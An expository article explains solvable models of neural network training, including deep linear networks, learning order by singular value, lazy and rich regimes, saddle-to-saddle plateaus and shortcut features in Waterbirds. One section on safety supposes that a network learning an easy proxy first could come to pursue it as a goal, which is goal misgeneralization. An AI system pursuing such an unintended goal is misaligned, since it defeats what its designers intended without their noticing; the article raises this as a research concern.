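# Solvable models of neural network training that predict which features are learned first

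## What a solvable model of learning predicts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time until the function gives good answers on a collection of examples. For most networks, nobody can work out the result without running the training. A few simplified networks, called solvable models, are exceptions. The equations that govern their training can be solved with pencil and paper, and the solutions describe the whole course of training, including which regularities in the data the network learns early and which it learns late. These models interest people who work on ordinary networks because the order they predict often appears, at least roughly, in networks far too complicated to solve.

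### From training steps to equations

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the parts of any such system: an architecture, a set of data, a task and a learning rule. The architecture is the form of the function. In the simplest kind, the multi-layer perceptron, the input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023, *Neural networks*). The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and their activity in response to an input is the network's representation of that input. The task is expressed as a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the right answers. A common choice is the squared error,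 which is the squared difference between output and target, summed over the examples.

The usual learning rule is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights $w$ a short way in the opposite direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of each step. As the steps shrink, the path of the weights approaches a smooth curve that satisfies $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$. This limit is called gradient flow, and theorists who solve models of training mostly work with it.

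The smallest example has one weight $w$, an input fixed at 1 and a target $s$. The output is $w$, the loss is $\tfrac12 (s-w)^2$, and gradient flow gives $dw/dt = s - w$. From a starting value $w_0$ the solution is

$$w(t) = s\,(1-e^{-t}) + w_0\,e^{-t}$$

The data determine $s$ and the starting point determines $w_0$, so the learning curve can be computed without simulating training. A model is "solvable" here if the whole learning curve comes from solving a few equations in quantities computed from the data and the starting weights. Gabrié and colleagues describe an exact solution for networks of any depth and data of any structure as a "gold standard" of understanding. Theorists have an exact solution for linear networks with squared loss, but none for ordinary networks.

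In the one-weight model, a weight that starts at zero covers half the distance to its target $s$ at $t = \ln 2$, whatever the value of $s$. With a learning rate of 0.1, that takes about seven steps. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) derive the same curve for every association that a linear network with a single layer of weights has to learn, so the network learns strong and weak associations in the same amount of time. With a second layer of weights, it learns the strong ones first.

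Simon and colleagues group the main solvable models by whether they are linear in the data or in the weights. A deep linear network has no nonlinear function between layers, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. Its training is still nonlinear because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. The other kind of model stays nonlinear in the data but approximates the network as linear in its weights, which works as long as the weights stay close to their initial values. Real networks are nonlinear in both the data and the weights. A few special models are too and can still be solved, but Simon and colleagues list a general one among the field's open problems.

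### The input-output correlation matrix and its modes

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyses a linear network with two layers of weights and squared error. Each example has a list of inputs $x$ and a list of targets $y$. The input-output correlation matrix has a row for each output and a column for each input, and each entry is the product of that target and that input, summed over the examples. (The name is a little loose, since the entries can exceed 1.) For a linear network, this matrix contains most of what matters about the data, and if the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and equally strong, it contains everything about the data that affects training.

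Here is an invented case with two inputs and two outputs. The network receives the name of a bird, coded as (1, 0) for a robin and (0, 1) for a duck, and has to predict how many hours a day the bird spends on land and on water. The robin spends three hours on land and one on water; the duck does the reverse. With land in the top row and the robin in the left column, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

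The right-hand side splits it into two pieces, each of which links one pattern over the inputs to one pattern over the outputs. The piece with the 2s covers what the birds have in common, two hours in each place. The other piece covers the contrast between them, shifting an hour towards land for the robin and towards water for the duck. The strength of a piece is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 4 for the common part and 2 for the contrast. These strengths are the singular values of the matrix, and each piece is a mode, one independent component of the input-output relationship. A standard procedure called the singular value decomposition splits any matrix this way.

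In a solvable model, the network learns each mode as a unit. A two-layer linear network that starts from small weights learns the mode of strength 4 sooner, so for a while it predicts two hours on land and two on water for either bird, which gets the total right but misses how the birds differ. The same decomposition finds categories in larger tables. The 2018 paper by Saxe and colleagues uses four items (canary, salmon, oak, rose) and properties such as moving, flying and having petals. The decomposition gives one mode that all four items share, one that separates animals from plants, and weaker ones that separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree.

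### Features, and the lazy and rich regimes

A mode is a piece of a matrix, whereas a feature is a property of the input that a network computes and can use for its output, such as whether a photograph shows a bird. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, treat a feature as the result of applying some function to the input, which is broad enough for most purposes. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of the features that networks learn, and Simon and colleagues list finding one as an open question.

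Modes need not correspond to features, and the mismatch is worst in the case that matters most for what follows. The Waterbirds benchmark consists of photographs of birds pasted onto photographs of places, and the classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background fits the bird in 95% of the training images; only 240 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. The bird is the intended feature, the one that defines the task as its designers mean it. The background is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in training but does not define the task.

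Suppose each picture is reduced to two numbers, +1 or −1 for the kind of bird and +1 or −1 for the kind of background. Averaged over the pictures, the product of bird and label is 1, and the product of background and label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. With a single output, the matrix is one row, (1, 0.9), and has only one mode, which blends bird and background. If the background fills more of the picture and so enters with three times the strength, the row becomes (1, 2.7), and the blend is mostly background although the bird is the better predictor. The inputs are also correlated with each other, and the matrix alone determines the learning dynamics only when they are uncorrelated. Recombining them can make them uncorrelated, but the new inputs are no longer bird and background. A shortcut is by definition correlated with the intended feature in training, so the solvable case with uncorrelated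 inputs excludes the situation in which shortcuts arise.

How much a network learns new features depends on the training regime. The regimes can be described using a kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move and the kernel stays as it was at the start. The network can still learn, because many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in the output. In the rich regime, also known as feature learning, the network's internal features change to fit the task. *Get rich quick* (2024) notes that people often define this regime as whatever is not lazy, and *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) characterizes it by a kernel that evolves throughout training.

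The same network can train in either the lazy or the rich regime, depending on how its output is scaled. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a smaller one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions that the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. According to the tutorial *The lazy (NTK) and rich ($\mu$P) regimes* (2024), rich training requires small outputs at the start. In lazy training, the starting kernel fixes the order of learning, while in rich training the order can change as the features change.

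### Background or bird: learned first, relied on, represented

Suppose an image classifier can use either the background or the animal to label a photo. We can ask which it learns first, which it relies on after training, and whether it represents both. People conflate these questions, but the answers can differ.

Testing a network throughout training shows which features it learns first. If its answers on pictures of ducks in a forest follow the forest early on and the duck only later, it learned the background first. For example, Lampinen and colleagues trained a four-layer network on artificial lists of 32 binary inputs to report an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs is odd). The network mastered the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, and by the end it reported both perfectly on new data.

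To test whether a network relies on a feature, one changes the feature and observes the effect on the output. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) reports that recognition systems that correctly identify cows on alpine pastures miss or misclassify them on a beach. *Noise or Signal* (2020) measures reliance on backgrounds as the difference in accuracy between pictures whose backgrounds suit the class and pictures with random backgrounds. The same study also trained models on backgrounds alone, and they reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. This shows how much usable information backgrounds contain, but a model given whole pictures might ignore that information, so the accuracy difference is also needed to test reliance.

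Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained the same network on several versions of the Waterbirds data. They report accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately.

| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary test pictures | Worst group, background replaced by grey |
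|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on plain grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When every bird in training appeared on its matching background, the network did worse than chance on its worst group, so it was following the background. With the background removed, it told the birds apart about as well as a network whose training data had no such correlation. So it could use the bird, but mostly didn't when the background was there. Not every lost point reflects reliance on a shortcut, as the bottom row shows. A network trained on birds against plain grey, with no shortcut to learn, also dropped to 75.2% on ordinary pictures, presumably because the real backgrounds acted as clutter.

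The grey-background scores already suggest that the network represents both features. A more direct test is whether a simple linear classifier can recover each feature from the activity of a hidden layer. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that on Waterbirds such a classifier predicts both the background and the bird type well. However, the Waterbirds networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a network from scratch on composite images, with an easy pair of handwritten digits in the top half and a harder pair of classes in the bottom half. When the top half predicted the label perfectly, the network relied on it entirely and scored 0% on its worst group. A linear classifier could still recover the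 harder feature with high accuracy when it was a pair of digits or of garments. For cars and trucks, the hardest pair, it could do so only if the top half sometimes did not match the label in training.

Networks do not always keep both features. In the synthetic data of *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), when two features predicted the label equally well, the network preferentially represented the one that was easier to read out before training. How strongly a network represents a feature is also a poor guide to its role in the computation. In the main example in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%, though the network computed both reliably. The gap narrowed but did not close when the experimenters taught the hard feature first, so part of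 it comes from the learning order. In the 2024 experiments, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so a network can represent a feature before it has learned anything.

### Why the order matters for safety

A shortcut and the intended feature may agree throughout training, as they do when every waterbird stands in front of water. The loss is then the same whichever one the network uses. If the network learns the shortcut first and the loss falls close to zero, little error remains to push it towards the intended feature. In a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, an easy proxy learned first might become the goal it pursues, and nobody would notice until pursuing the proxy no longer achieved what was intended. Researchers call competent pursuit of an unintended goal in unfamiliar situations goal misgeneralization,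 and have produced it in small agents. With a theory that predicted the order of learning, they might foresee the problem before training began. Each step of this argument is open to doubt. A network may learn the intended feature after the shortcut and come to rely on it, and a feature that influences a classifier's answer is far from being a goal. Simon and colleagues give safety as one reason for wanting a theory of training, but they compare that theory to physics and the study of a model's goals to psychology, and place the two at opposite ends of the science.

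## Deep linear networks learn the strongest correlations first

Adding a second layer of weights to a linear network makes the time needed to learn a mode depend on the mode's singular value. Saxe and colleagues derived this in 2013.

### From weight equations to separate modes

Call the two weight matrices $W_1$ (input to hidden layer) and $W_2$ (hidden layer to output), so that the output for an input $x$ is $W_2W_1x$. With half the squared error as the loss, gradient flow gives

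$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^{T}\left(\Sigma^{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma^{xx}\right),\qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt}=\left(\Sigma^{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma^{xx}\right)W_1^{T}$$

Here $\Sigma^{yx}$ is the input-output correlation matrix, and $\Sigma^{xx}$ is the correlation matrix of the inputs. Time $t$ counts training steps, and $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate, so $\tau$ is 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The term in brackets is the error, the part of the correlations that the network has not yet captured. Each layer changes in proportion to the error multiplied by the other layer's weights, and most of the results below follow from this multiplication. If $W_2$ is tiny, $W_1$ hardly changes however large the error is, and vice versa.

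As they stand, the equations tie every weight to every other. Saxe and colleagues first assume whitened inputs, meaning inputs that are uncorrelated and equally strong, so that $\Sigma^{xx}$ is the identity matrix and drops out. They then write the correlation matrix as its singular value decomposition, $\Sigma^{yx}=USV^{T}$. The columns of $V$ are the input patterns, the columns of $U$ are the output patterns, and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values. The change of variables is

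$$W_1=\overline{W}_1V^{T},\qquad W_2=U\,\overline{W}_2$$

The new weights connect whole patterns to the hidden units. For the robin and the duck, the new input coordinates are what the two birds have in common and how they differ. $U$ and $V$ only rotate the coordinates, and substituting them in leaves

$$\tau\frac{d\overline{W}_1}{dt}=\overline{W}_2^{T}\left(S-\overline{W}_2\overline{W}_1\right),\qquad \tau\frac{d\overline{W}_2}{dt}=\left(S-\overline{W}_2\overline{W}_1\right)\overline{W}_1^{T}$$

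The target is now diagonal, with one number per mode, but the modes can still interfere with each other in the hidden layer. Let $a_\alpha$ be the list of weights from input pattern $\alpha$ to the hidden units, and $b_\alpha$ the list from the hidden units to output pattern $\alpha$. Then

$$\tau\frac{da_\alpha}{dt}=(s_\alpha-a_\alpha\cdot b_\alpha)\,b_\alpha-\sum_{\gamma\neq\alpha}(a_\alpha\cdot b_\gamma)\,b_\gamma$$

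and the equation for $b_\alpha$ is the same with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. The first term makes the two lists for one mode grow and line up with each other until their product equals $s_\alpha$. The second term is competition between modes for the hidden units, and it pushes the weights of different modes towards right angles.

The competition makes the equations hard to solve from an arbitrary start, so Saxe and colleagues pick starting weights for which it vanishes. Each mode gets its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to all the others, and both of its lists point along that direction. Modes that do not overlap at the start never come to overlap, so each one reduces to two numbers, its weight in the first layer and its weight in the second:

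$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab)$$

What matters for the output is the product $u=ab$, the strength that the mode has reached in the network. By the product rule,

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=(a^2+b^2)(s-u)$$

The difference $a^2-b^2$ stays constant throughout training, because the two squares always grow at the same rate. If the layers start out balanced, with $a=b$, they stay balanced, so $a^2+b^2=2u$ and

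$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u)$$

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a fixed limit. While $u$ is small, it grows exponentially at the rate $2s/\tau$, and as it approaches $s$ the growth dies away. Separating the variables and integrating gives the time needed to get from $u_0$ to $u$, and inverting that gives the whole learning curve:

$$t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{u\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u)},\qquad u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0}$$

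The curve is a sigmoid that levels off at $s$. The time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its singular value, apart from a logarithmic factor that changes slowly.

### Two modes worked through

Setting $u=s/2$ in the first formula gives the time at which a mode reaches half its final strength, $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/u_0-1)$. Suppose the data contain modes of strength 3 and 1, both starting at $u_0=0.001$. The strong mode reaches its halfway point at $\frac{\tau}{6}\ln 2999$, about $1.33\tau$, and the weak mode reaches it at $\frac{\tau}{2}\ln 999$, about $3.45\tau$. At a learning rate of 0.01, these times correspond to steps 133 and 345.

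With a single layer of weights starting from zero, each mode follows the one-weight equation, $\tau\,du/dt=s-u$, and reaches half strength at $0.69\tau$. The table shows how much of each mode this network and the deep linear network have learned as training proceeds.

| Time | Two layers, mode of strength 3 | Two layers, mode of strength 1 | One layer, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1\tau$ | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
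| $2\tau$ | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| $3\tau$ | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| $4\tau$ | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| $5\tau$ | 100% | 96% | 99% |

At $2\tau$ the two-layer network has nearly finished learning the strong mode and has barely started on the weak one. Both networks can compute the same functions and see the same data, so the order comes from the extra layer. In the one-layer network, the strong mode grows faster because its error is larger, but it also has further to grow, so the two modes take equally long to learn. In the two-layer network, growth is also proportional to the strength already reached, so a mode with a larger singular value compounds at a higher rate and a small early lead becomes a large one.

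Smaller starting weights separate the modes more cleanly. Starting from $u_0=10^{-6}$ instead of $0.001$, the two modes reach half strength at about $2.5\tau$ and $6.9\tau$. Going from 10% to 90% of full strength takes about $0.73\tau$ for the strong mode and $2.2\tau$ for the weak one, whatever the starting size. With a smaller start, each mode therefore appears later and its rise looks more sudden.

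Real networks do not start with their weights lined up along the modes of the data, so Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated networks with small random starting weights. They used 32 orthogonal inputs, each representing an item with a target list of 1,000 properties, and generated the properties from a family tree with five levels of branching. Each property started with a random value at the root and flipped with probability 0.1 along every branch, so closely related items had similar lists. They trained a linear network and a nonlinear one whose hidden units applied tanh, which is nearly a straight line for small inputs and flattens out for large ones. During training, they computed the nonlinear network's input-output correlations and measured how much of each mode these contained.

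The formula was a reasonable approximation to both networks for the seven modes that Saxe and colleagues plotted. They also measured how far the halfway times departed from the formula over 100 random starts, and traced the delay to competition between modes and to the flattening of tanh. The test favored the formula because the inputs were exactly orthogonal, as the theory requires, and tanh units behave almost linearly while the weights are small. Saxe and colleagues wrote that the agreement with nonlinear networks is "likely to be problem dependent", and that they did not expect their solutions to stay accurate once a network's units leave the linear range.

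### Broad categories before fine ones

In the family-tree data, the modes correspond to the branchings of the tree. Saxe and colleagues used this correspondence in their 2018 paper on semantic development to explain an earlier finding by Rogers and McClelland. A nonlinear network learning about living things first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and later the individual species. Developmental psychologists report that children also generally learn broad distinctions before finer ones.

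The example with the canary, salmon, oak and rose can be worked out by hand. Saxe and colleagues simulated a version with seven properties: one shared by all four items, one shared by the two animals, one shared by the two plants, and one unique to each item. Up to a common factor, the singular values are $\sqrt7\approx2.65$ for what all the items share, $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ for animals against plants, and 1 each for canary against salmon and oak against rose. Starting from $u_0=0.001$, the halfway times are about $1.5\tau$, $2.2\tau$ and $3.5\tau$. The network first treats all four items as the same generic living thing, then separates animals from plants, and then learns to separate canary from salmon and oak from rose at the same time.

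For large trees, the singular values can be calculated exactly. Broader distinctions have larger singular values because they involve more items and properties. When each node has many branches, the learning time at a given level grows roughly as the square root of the number of categories there. Other things equal, a level with 100 categories takes about five times as long to learn as a level with four. A network with one layer of weights does not show this progression.

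Learning in stages also makes the network temporarily predict things that nothing in the data supports. In the data, only the canary can fly. The modes for all living things and for animals each add 0.25 to the prediction that the salmon can fly, and the mode that separates the canary from the salmon subtracts 0.5. The network learns the first two modes earlier, so this prediction rises towards 0.5 in the middle of training before falling back to zero, even though the total error falls throughout. Saxe and colleagues call this an illusory correlation and compare it to children's belief that worms have bones. In the one-layer network, the three contributions grow in proportion, so they always cancel.

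Something similar can happen to classification accuracy. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) uses the same kind of model and distinguishes the singular values, which set how fast each mode grows, from the singular vectors, which set how each mode changes the scores that decide between classes. A mode may therefore be the best way to reduce the loss and still push some examples towards the wrong class until a later mode corrects it.

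The network learns the broad categories first here because they are the strongest, but other data could reverse the order, as in one case in the 2018 paper. If the categories at some finer level are so unlike one another that their similarity is negative, the broad distinctions above them weaken and the finer level strengthens, so the network learns the finer level first. Saxe and colleagues suggest that this might explain why people are quicker to name something as a bird than as an animal or a robin, but they did not measure the similarities in anyone's experience.

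### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes whitened inputs, squared loss, small training steps, and starting weights that are small, balanced between the layers and aligned with the modes. The simulations agree with the formula because small random weights approximately satisfy the last two conditions and the overlap between modes decays during training, but this agreement may not hold for larger starting weights.

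Suppose that the layers are unbalanced. Writing $c$ for the constant difference $a^2-b^2$, the general equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=\sqrt{c^2+4u^2}\;(s-u)$$

If one layer starts with a weight of 10 and the other with zero, $c$ is 100, and the square root stays close to 100 for both the strong and the weak mode. Both reach half strength after $0.69\tau/100$, so neither is learned first. The two-layer network behaves like a fast one-layer network, which is the lazy regime in a linear model. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys the results on starting weights and similarly describes how networks that start near zero learn the singular values one after another, largest first, while networks that start far from zero learn them all together and faster. *From Lazy to Rich* extends the exact solutions to layers of unequal size and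 to starting weights that already encode some knowledge.

Prior knowledge can also reverse the order. If the weak mode in the worked example starts at 0.1 while the strong one still starts at 0.001, the weak mode reaches half strength at $1.10\tau$, before the strong one at $1.33\tau$. Pretrained weights could supply a head start like this. A change of optimizer could also reverse the order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that under spectral gradient descent, an idealized method, all the modes grow at the same rate, so the small ones finish first.

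A linear network with at least as many hidden units as modes learns every mode if trained for long enough, and the order in which it learns them does not affect the final function. With fewer hidden units, it learns only the strongest modes. For example, a network with two hidden units, trained on the four living things, would learn what they share and the split between animals and plants, but not the difference between a canary and a salmon.

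The solution depends on squared loss, which keeps the error on each mode equal to $s-u$, but classifiers usually train on other losses. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$ and the logistic loss, all the outputs are near zero at the start, so the negative gradient of the loss with respect to each output is about half that example's label. The modes therefore begin to grow in the same order, at half the rate. Later, the examples that the network already classifies well contribute less to the gradient than the others. This changes the effective correlation matrix, so the modes start to mix and the solution no longer holds.

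The analysis in the 2018 paper requires a learning rate far below one divided by the product of the largest singular value and the number of examples. Practical training also computes each step from a random sample of the data, which adds noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) simulated this noise in a network of depth six whose target had five singular values. With full gradients, the network learned the five in descending order. Noisy gradients preserved the stages but made each mode take longer to learn.

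### Correlated inputs

Whitened inputs are the assumption that real data break most plainly. The 2013 paper shows that the solution survives if the input patterns that matter for the task are also the independent axes along which the inputs vary. Each mode then has two numbers, its singular value $s$ and the variance $d$ of its input pattern. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, give the closed forms, which solve

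$$\text{two layers: } \tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-d\,u),\qquad \text{one layer: } \tau\frac{du}{dt}=s-d\,u$$

Both networks end at $s/d$, but the two-layer network approaches it at a rate set by $s$ and the one-layer network at a rate set by $d$. So when some input patterns vary more than others, the one-layer network also learns modes in a particular order, which can be the opposite of the two-layer network's order. For example, suppose one mode has $s=1$ and $d=2$ and another has $s=3$ and $d=1$. The one-layer network reaches the halfway point of the first mode at $0.35\tau$ and of the second at $0.69\tau$. The two-layer network, starting from 0.001, reaches the halfway point of the second mode at $1.33\tau$ and of the first at $3.1\tau$.

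Saxe and colleagues found that the alignment condition holds approximately for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It does not hold in the case of a shortcut. In the two-number version of Waterbirds, with bird and background entering at equal strength, the single mode is the blend (1, 0.9), whereas the independent axes of the inputs are the sum and the difference of bird and background. The formula therefore does not apply, but the weight equations still do, and they show roughly what happens. While the weights are small, the term with $\Sigma^{xx}$ is negligible, so the network grows along the blend and comes to put nearly equal weight on the bird and the background. The remaining error then lies almost entirely in the difference between them, which is zero except in the 5% of pictures where they disagree. Gradient descent slowly moves weight from the background to the bird,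 and a linear network with squared loss eventually relies on the bird alone if training continues for long enough. If training stops early, the network still relies on both.

A more ordinary source of correlation is the bias term, a constant that most networks add in each layer. It acts as an extra input that is always 1. For a task with tree-structured categories, Rubruck and colleagues show that the alignment condition still holds with bias terms, and that these terms strengthen the mode for the average target. The network therefore begins by giving nearly the same output to every input, the average of the correct answers. It learns how common each answer is before it learns any feature that tells inputs apart. This happened in linear networks and in convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) trained on digits arranged into a hierarchy. People who learned a version of the task over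 three days showed signs of the same early behavior. Linear networks without bias terms did not show it on this task, though correlations among the inputs could produce it without them.

### More than two layers

The aligned and balanced solution extends to any number $L$ of weight layers. If every layer contributes equally to a mode, Saxe and colleagues obtain

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=L\,u^{\,2-2/L}\,(s-u)$$

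For $L=1$ the power of $u$ is zero, which gives the one-layer equation, and for $L=2$ it is one, which gives the logistic equation. With three layers the power is $4/3$, so a mode grows even more slowly while $u$ is small. If both modes of the worked example again start at $u_0=0.001$, they reach half strength at about $3.1\tau$ and $9.1\tau$ with three layers, compared with $1.33\tau$ and $3.45\tau$ with two. When the strong mode reaches half strength, the weak mode is at 1.4% of its final strength in the two-layer network and 0.3% in the three-layer one.

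Depth also changes how the waiting time depends on the starting weights. With two layers, the wait grows with the logarithm of $1/u_0$, so making $u_0$ a thousand times smaller roughly doubles it. With three layers, the wait is proportional to one over the starting weight in each layer, so the same change makes it about ten times longer. *The Accuracy Well* also finds that depth beyond two layers adds a mechanism that strongly separates the growth of the modes, but makes the equations for arbitrary starting weights harder to analyse.

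Deeper networks need not train much more slowly. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers of units on MNIST, starting each from aligned weights and tuning its learning rate separately. As their theory had predicted, the number of steps needed levelled off with depth. In their formula, the extra delay is roughly $s/u_0$, up to a constant, so it stays finite at any depth but becomes very long when $u_0$ is tiny. The delay can be long even when the individual weights are not tiny. With 99 layers of weights and $u_0=0.001$, each layer starts with a weight of about 0.93 for the mode, but the product of these weights is so small that the gradient almost vanishes and the loss hardly changes during the delay.

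## Plateaus and jumps: training as movement between saddle points

When a deep linear network starts from small weights and its modes differ enough in strength, their sigmoid curves rise one after another, and the loss alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops. Theorists call this incremental learning. They also call it saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because the weights stay close to a saddle point during each plateau and move towards the next one during each drop. This description does not need an exact solution, so it can also cover networks with nonlinear units.

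### Why small weights start near a saddle

At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss can still fall in some direction. The smallest example is a two-layer network with one weight per layer, $a$ and $b$, that learns a single mode of strength $s$ with the loss $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$. The gradient is $-b(s-ab)$ for $a$ and $-a(s-ab)$ for $b$, so it is zero when both weights are zero. From there, the loss falls if the weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. With $s=1$ and both weights at 0.001, the gradient for each weight has a magnitude of only about 0.001, so training starts on a plateau. A one-layer network that starts from the same value has a gradient of magnitude about 1 and therefore no plateau.

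With two modes of strength 3 and 1, training could come to rest at four settings, where the network has learned neither mode, only the strong one, only the weak one, or both. The loss is half the sum of the squared strengths still missing, which gives 5, 0.5, 4.5 and 0. All but the last are saddles. Starting from small weights, the network stays near a loss of 5, drops to about 0.5, stays there, and then drops to zero. It never comes near the saddle at 4.5, because the strong mode has grown long before the weak one is complete. With ten modes there are 1,024 such settings, and a theory of learning order has to predict which of them the network passes near.

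How small the starting weights must be for learning to happen in clear stages depends on the network's depth. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) studies a model in which the strength of each component is a single weight raised to the power $N$, the number of layers. It calls the learning of two components incremental if the stronger one nearly reaches its final value before the weaker one has changed much. Suppose the final strengths are 1.1 and 1, and the stronger component must reach 90% of its final value before the weaker one reaches 10%. Two layers then require a starting strength of about $3.5\times10^{-21}$, or a starting weight of $6\times10^{-11}$. For three layers, the paper's bounds put the largest workable starting strength between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-4}$, or a starting weight between 0.005 and 0.05. As the two final strengths approach each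 other, the requirement tightens exponentially for two layers but only polynomially for more. Two-layer networks therefore show clear stages only when the components' strengths are well separated or the starting weights are extremely small.

### What theorists have proved about linear networks

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) dropped the exact solution's assumptions of whitened inputs and aligned weights. They drew the starting weights at random with variance $w^{-\gamma}$, where $w$ is the number of units in each hidden layer. If $\gamma$ is below 1, a very wide network starts close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle, and it trains in the lazy regime. If $\gamma$ is above 1, it starts close to a saddle and far from any solution. With 10,000 units per hidden layer, the boundary at $\gamma = 1$ corresponds to a typical weight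 of 0.01.

Jacot and colleagues studied the limit in which the starting weights shrink towards zero. They proved that the network leaves the saddle at the origin along a path on which every layer has rank one, so the network computes a single mode. The proof shows that this happens with probability 1 for networks with up to three layers of weights, and with probability at least one half for deeper ones. They conjecture that the network then passes a series of saddles of increasing rank until it fits the data. In support, they trained a four-layer network to reconstruct a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three from some of its entries, and the loss showed three plateaus.

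The full sequence has been proved only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights and no hidden unit mixes two inputs. Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, gives a complete description for cases where the components interact, and notes that earlier complete descriptions covered only components that learn independently. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, also follow the whole path as the starting weights approach zero. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends this to more general two-layer networks and to deep networks with generic starting directions.

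Because these results allow correlated inputs, a diagonal network can illustrate how a shortcut behaves. Take the two-number version of Waterbirds in which the background enters at three times the strength of the bird. Let $u_1$ be the weight that a balanced two-layer diagonal network has put on the bird and $u_2$ the weight on the background. Gradient flow gives

$$\tau\frac{du_1}{dt}=2u_1\,(1-u_1-2.7\,u_2),\qquad \tau\frac{du_2}{dt}=2u_2\,(2.7-2.7\,u_1-9\,u_2)$$

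Both weights start at 0.001. The background weight grows faster, passes half of its plateau value at about $1.1\tau$ and levels off at 0.3. The network is now near a saddle. It classifies every picture by its background, which gives the right answer for 95% of the training set, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.095. The bracket in the bird's equation has shrunk from 1 to 0.19, because the background already accounts for most of what the bird could explain. The bird weight therefore grows about five times more slowly than at the start and reaches half strength only at about $14\tau$. As the bird weight grows, the background weight shrinks back towards zero. If training stops at $10\tau$, the classifier still relies on the shortcut.

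### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, extend the picture beyond linear networks. They consider any layer whose output is a sum over units:

$$f(x)=g_{\text{out}}\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{H}\phi\big(g_{\text{in}}(x);u_i\big)\,v_i\right)$$

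Here $u_i$ are the incoming weights of unit $i$ and $v_i$ its outgoing weights, $\phi$ is the function each unit computes, and $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ are the layers before and after. A unit may be an ordinary hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head (a component that lets a language model combine information from different places in a text).

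Suppose a network with one hidden unit has trained until its gradient is zero, at the best solution possible with one unit. This solution probably does not fit the data. Now add a second unit with all its weights at zero. For common activation functions whose output is zero at zero, the wider network computes the same function, and its gradient is still zero. The new incoming weights get no gradient because the outgoing weights are zero, and the new outgoing weights get none because the unit's output is zero. So the point where the narrow network stopped is also a fixed point of the wider one, which Zhang and colleagues call an embedded fixed point. In the wider network it is usually a saddle, since the extra unit adds a direction in which the loss can fall.

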